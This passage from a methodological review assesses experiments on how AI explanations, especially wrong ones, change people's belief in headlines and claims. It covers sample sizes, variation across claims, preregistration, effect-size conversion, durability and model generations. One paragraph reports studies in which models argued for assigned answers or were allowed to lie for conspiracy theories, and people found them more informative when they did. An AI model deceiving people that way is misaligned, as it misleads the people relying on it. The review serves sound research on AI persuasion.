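These numbers matter most for null results. The first study by Gong and colleagues was too small to rule out a moderate confirmation bias, so they were right to say only that they found no "strong evidence" of one. Researchers are often less careful. Cohen describes a review of 54 psychology articles, seven of which treated a non-significant result as confirming that there was no effect. Those seven had a median chance of only 25 percent of detecting a medium effect.

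### How many claims the result rests on

A study can collect thousands of ratings on just a few claims. Danry and colleagues found that adding reasons to a wrong verdict raised belief in false headlines by about a quarter of a point. Their regression assumed independent errors across 11,780 ratings, but those ratings came from 589 people and covered 28 headlines, only 11 of which were false.

Suppose the effect of the reasons varies from headline to headline with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. Even with unlimited participants, an average over 11 headlines would then have a standard error of 0.4/√11, or 0.12, and a 95 percent margin of error of about 0.27 points. A different set of false headlines might therefore show no effect. With 66 false headlines, the number He and colleagues used, the margin would be 0.10 points. The 0.4 figure is invented, but anyone could estimate the real one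 from the public data.

A suitable analysis allows for differences between claims as well as between people. He and colleagues found the same results when they checked them with a model that let the average change in trust vary by headline. In the conspiracy-theory experiments by Costello and others, each participant named their own theory, which avoided much of the problem because no single claim could dominate the average.

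### Whether the researchers planned the test

Researchers can preregister a study by publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data. Otherwise they may try many comparisons and report only the ones that succeed. If there is no real effect, 20 independent tests have a 64 percent chance of producing at least one result with p < 0.05.

Danry and colleagues preregistered their main analysis, but not the comparison behind their paper's title claim that wrong explanations change beliefs more often than honest ones. They also tested ten characteristics of readers and explanations, from trust in AI to word count, separately for true and false headlines. Each of these roughly 20 tests could produce a false positive, so the findings about self-rated knowledge and logical validity (both p = 0.02) need replication.

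Recchia and colleagues preregistered eight hypotheses and listed the corrections they later made to their plan, so readers can tell the planned tests from the unplanned ones. Gong and colleagues decided to test for confirmation bias only after seeing the usefulness ratings.

### Why the effects can't simply be averaged

The main studies used different measures. Gong and colleagues counted correct answers, Danry and colleagues measured belief from 1 to 5, and He and colleagues measured trust on a five-point scale. Recchia and colleagues used log-odds, and the conspiracy-theory experiments used a scale from 0 to 100.

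Some of these measures can miss reinforcement completely. When the watermelon reader goes from 60 to 80 percent sure that the seeds are harmful, her answer is wrong both times, so her accuracy doesn't change. An average that included accuracy scores would count her as unaffected.

Even when two studies measure belief, the size of a change depends on where people start. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, participants moved toward the model's answer by an average of 1.33 in log-odds. To convert this to percentage points:

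1. Raise *e* to the power of 1.33, which gives 3.78. This is the factor by which the odds grew.
2. Turn the starting belief into odds. For 53 percent, that is 0.53/0.47, or 1.13.
3. Multiply to get 4.26, and turn the odds back into a probability: 4.26/5.26, or 81 percent.

The change is 28 points. The same shift in log-odds would move someone from 10 to 30 percent, a change of 20 points, or from 90 to 97 percent, a change of 7 points.

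Dividing each effect by its standard deviation puts everything in the same units, but the result depends on the method used. In Gong and colleagues' first study, accuracy was 57.7 percent without an explanation and 73.1 percent with a content explanation. The odds of a correct answer doubled, an increase of 0.69 in log-odds. A common formula multiplies this by 0.55 to estimate a standardised effect, giving 0.38. But dividing the 15.4-point difference by the standard deviation of people's scores, about 16 points, gives 0.96.

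The second figure is larger because each person's score averages eight answers, which reduces random variation. A longer quiz would make it larger still, even if the explanations were no more effective. Anyone combining studies therefore has to standardise the same measure in every study, either single answers or whole scores.

The studies also made different comparisons. Danry and colleagues compared explanations with verdicts alone, Gong and colleagues compared them with nothing, and He and colleagues compared ratings before and after a conversation. Even if the comparisons matched, averaging the effects would not measure confirmation bias, because each is an overall effect. It would be better to get the original data and estimate the interaction in each study on the same scale.

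### Whether the effect lasts

None of the main experiments on wrong explanations tested people again on a later day. Hsu, Dai and colleagues ran such a test for correct explanations. Their 215 American participants rated eight claims from PolitiFact, four of them false, then saw the same claims again. One group saw the false claims with a warning label, another saw them with the label's stop sign and a one-sentence explanation by GPT-4, and a control group saw only the claims. Participants rated the claims again immediately afterwards and once more a day or two later.

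| False claims judged correctly | Before | Immediately after | A day or two later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 41% | 77% | 69% |
| Warning label | 40% | 72% | 66% |
| Neither | 40% | 38% | 38% |

Compared with the change in the control group, the explanation improved accuracy by 38 points at first and 30 points a day or two later. The label improved it by 34 points and then 28. Both groups therefore kept about four-fifths of the benefit, although a day or two is a short delay. Hsu, Dai and colleagues suggest testing again after a week, and cite research in which the effects of warning labels faded.

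The researchers describe the two methods as equivalent, but their data can't establish that. Assuming equal group sizes and independent answers, the 95 percent interval for the immediate difference of 5 points would run from 2 points in favour of the label to 12 in favour of the explanation. The researchers also excluded people in the label and explanation groups who didn't recall seeing any attempt to debunk fake news. This probably made those groups more attentive on average than the control group, which would exaggerate the effects of both methods.

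A delayed test could also reveal a bias that an immediate test misses. People might accept an unwelcome explanation at first but forget it sooner than a welcome one. Grady, Ditto and Loftus (2021), cited by Hsu, Dai and colleagues, found that fake-news warnings help briefly but partisan bias returns with time. The effect of a wrong explanation might also fade, or it might last, as the effect of the invented firefighter theories did in Anderson and colleagues' experiment.

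### From experiments to ordinary use

Most participants in the main studies were Americans doing paid tasks online. Gong and colleagues' first study accepted only people who had completed at least 1,000 tasks on the recruitment site. People with that much practice may read more carefully than most, or expect researchers to show them false material.

Participants also had to engage with the AI. He and colleagues required at least one exchange about each headline, and Gong and colleagues removed people who failed a question about the explanation. Many readers outside the laboratory would never consult the AI, so the average effect on everyone who sees a false headline is probably smaller than in these studies. The effect could be larger among people who ask a chatbot themselves, because they chose the question and want an answer.

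Researchers prefer claims with clear labels, but the label doesn't always answer the question a reader cares about. One false claim used by Hsu, Dai and colleagues was that only about 20 percent of asylum applicants qualify. GPT-4's explanation put the figure at about 30 percent. A reader could accept that correction and still believe that most applicants don't qualify, since 30 percent is also a minority. Prior beliefs may matter more for disputed or partly true claims, which Gong and colleagues excluded.

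A change in belief may not change what people do. A later version of the conspiracy-theory paper, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, adds a fourth experiment, bringing the total to 3,996 participants. Arguments against a conspiracy theory had a large positive effect on participants' mock social media posts, while arguments for one had little effect.

Most of the main experiments used models from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, which are now well out of date. Newer models make fewer mistakes on questions like these. In the experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, ChatGPT 3.5 labelled only 15 percent of true headlines as true. The chatbots used by He and colleagues, which ran on GPT-5.1 with web search, did so for 80 to 91 percent. That is a large improvement, although the headlines differed and the newer chatbots could consult fact-checking sites.

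On the other hand, newer models may defend their remaining mistakes more skilfully. Recchia and colleagues cite a study by Khan and colleagues (2024) in which models argued for an assigned answer. Judges agreed more often with stronger models and became less accurate as a result. In the enlarged conspiracy study, several frontier models had no consistent advantage when arguing for the truth, and people rated the models as more informative and collaborative when the models argued for a conspiracy theory. However, these models were allowed to lie, which is different from making an honest mistake.

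The closest comparison doesn't suggest that newer models are more persuasive when wrong. GPT-3's wrong explanations moved ratings of true headlines by 0.94 points in Danry and colleagues' experiment, and the GPT-5.1 chatbots' wrong verdicts moved them by 0.96 to 1.02. For false headlines, GPT-3 moved ratings further. But the comparison is inexact because one study measured belief and the other measured trust, and Danry and colleagues had selected GPT-3's best explanations.

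As a chatbot becomes more accurate, each of its mistakes can become more harmful, even if its writing doesn't improve. Suppose the watermelon reader knows that a chatbot is right 70 percent of the time. Its verdict has a likelihood ratio of 2.3, so a wrong answer that agrees with her should raise her confidence from 60 to 78 percent. If the chatbot is right 90 percent of the time, the ratio is 9 and the same wrong answer should raise her confidence to 93 percent.

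Over 100 questions like hers, the first chatbot makes 30 mistakes that each raise a false belief by 18 points, and the second makes 10 that each raise one by 33. The second chatbot does over a third less harm in total, but each of its mistakes does nearly twice as much. Newer models will probably do less harm overall if people use them for the same questions, though that advantage could disappear if people consult them much more often or stop checking their answers.

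### The checks applied to the main studies

| Study | Prior belief measured? | Tested whether it mattered? | People and claims | Main caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues, Study 1 | Yes | Only indirectly, using unchanged answers | 213 people, up to 12 claims | Small groups and an unplanned test |
| Gong and colleagues, Study 2 | No | No | 231 people, 24 claims | No way to tell whose beliefs an explanation supported |
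| Danry and colleagues | Yes | No, but the public data would allow it | 589 people, 28 headlines | Only 11 false headlines |
| DeVerna and colleagues | No, only political party | By party | 2,159 people, 40 headlines | Only four clear mistakes by the model |
| Si and colleagues | No | No | 80 people, 20 claims each | Some people may have given the wrong answer anyway |
| Recchia and colleagues, Study 1 | Yes | No, only whether the model's accuracy mattered | 192 people, 192 questions | The clearest benefit came from an unplanned test |
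| He and colleagues | Yes, as trust | By political distance, not initial trust | 705 people, 132 headlines | Few wrong verdicts on false headlines |
| Costello and colleagues, first three experiments | Yes | By general belief in conspiracies | 2,724 people, each with their own theory | No firm believers or firm sceptics |
| *Just the Facts* | Yes | Yes, but only for arguments against the belief | 2,193 people, each with their own theory | No congruent explanations |
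| Hsu, Dai and colleagues | Yes | No | 215 people, 24 claims | Every explanation was correct |
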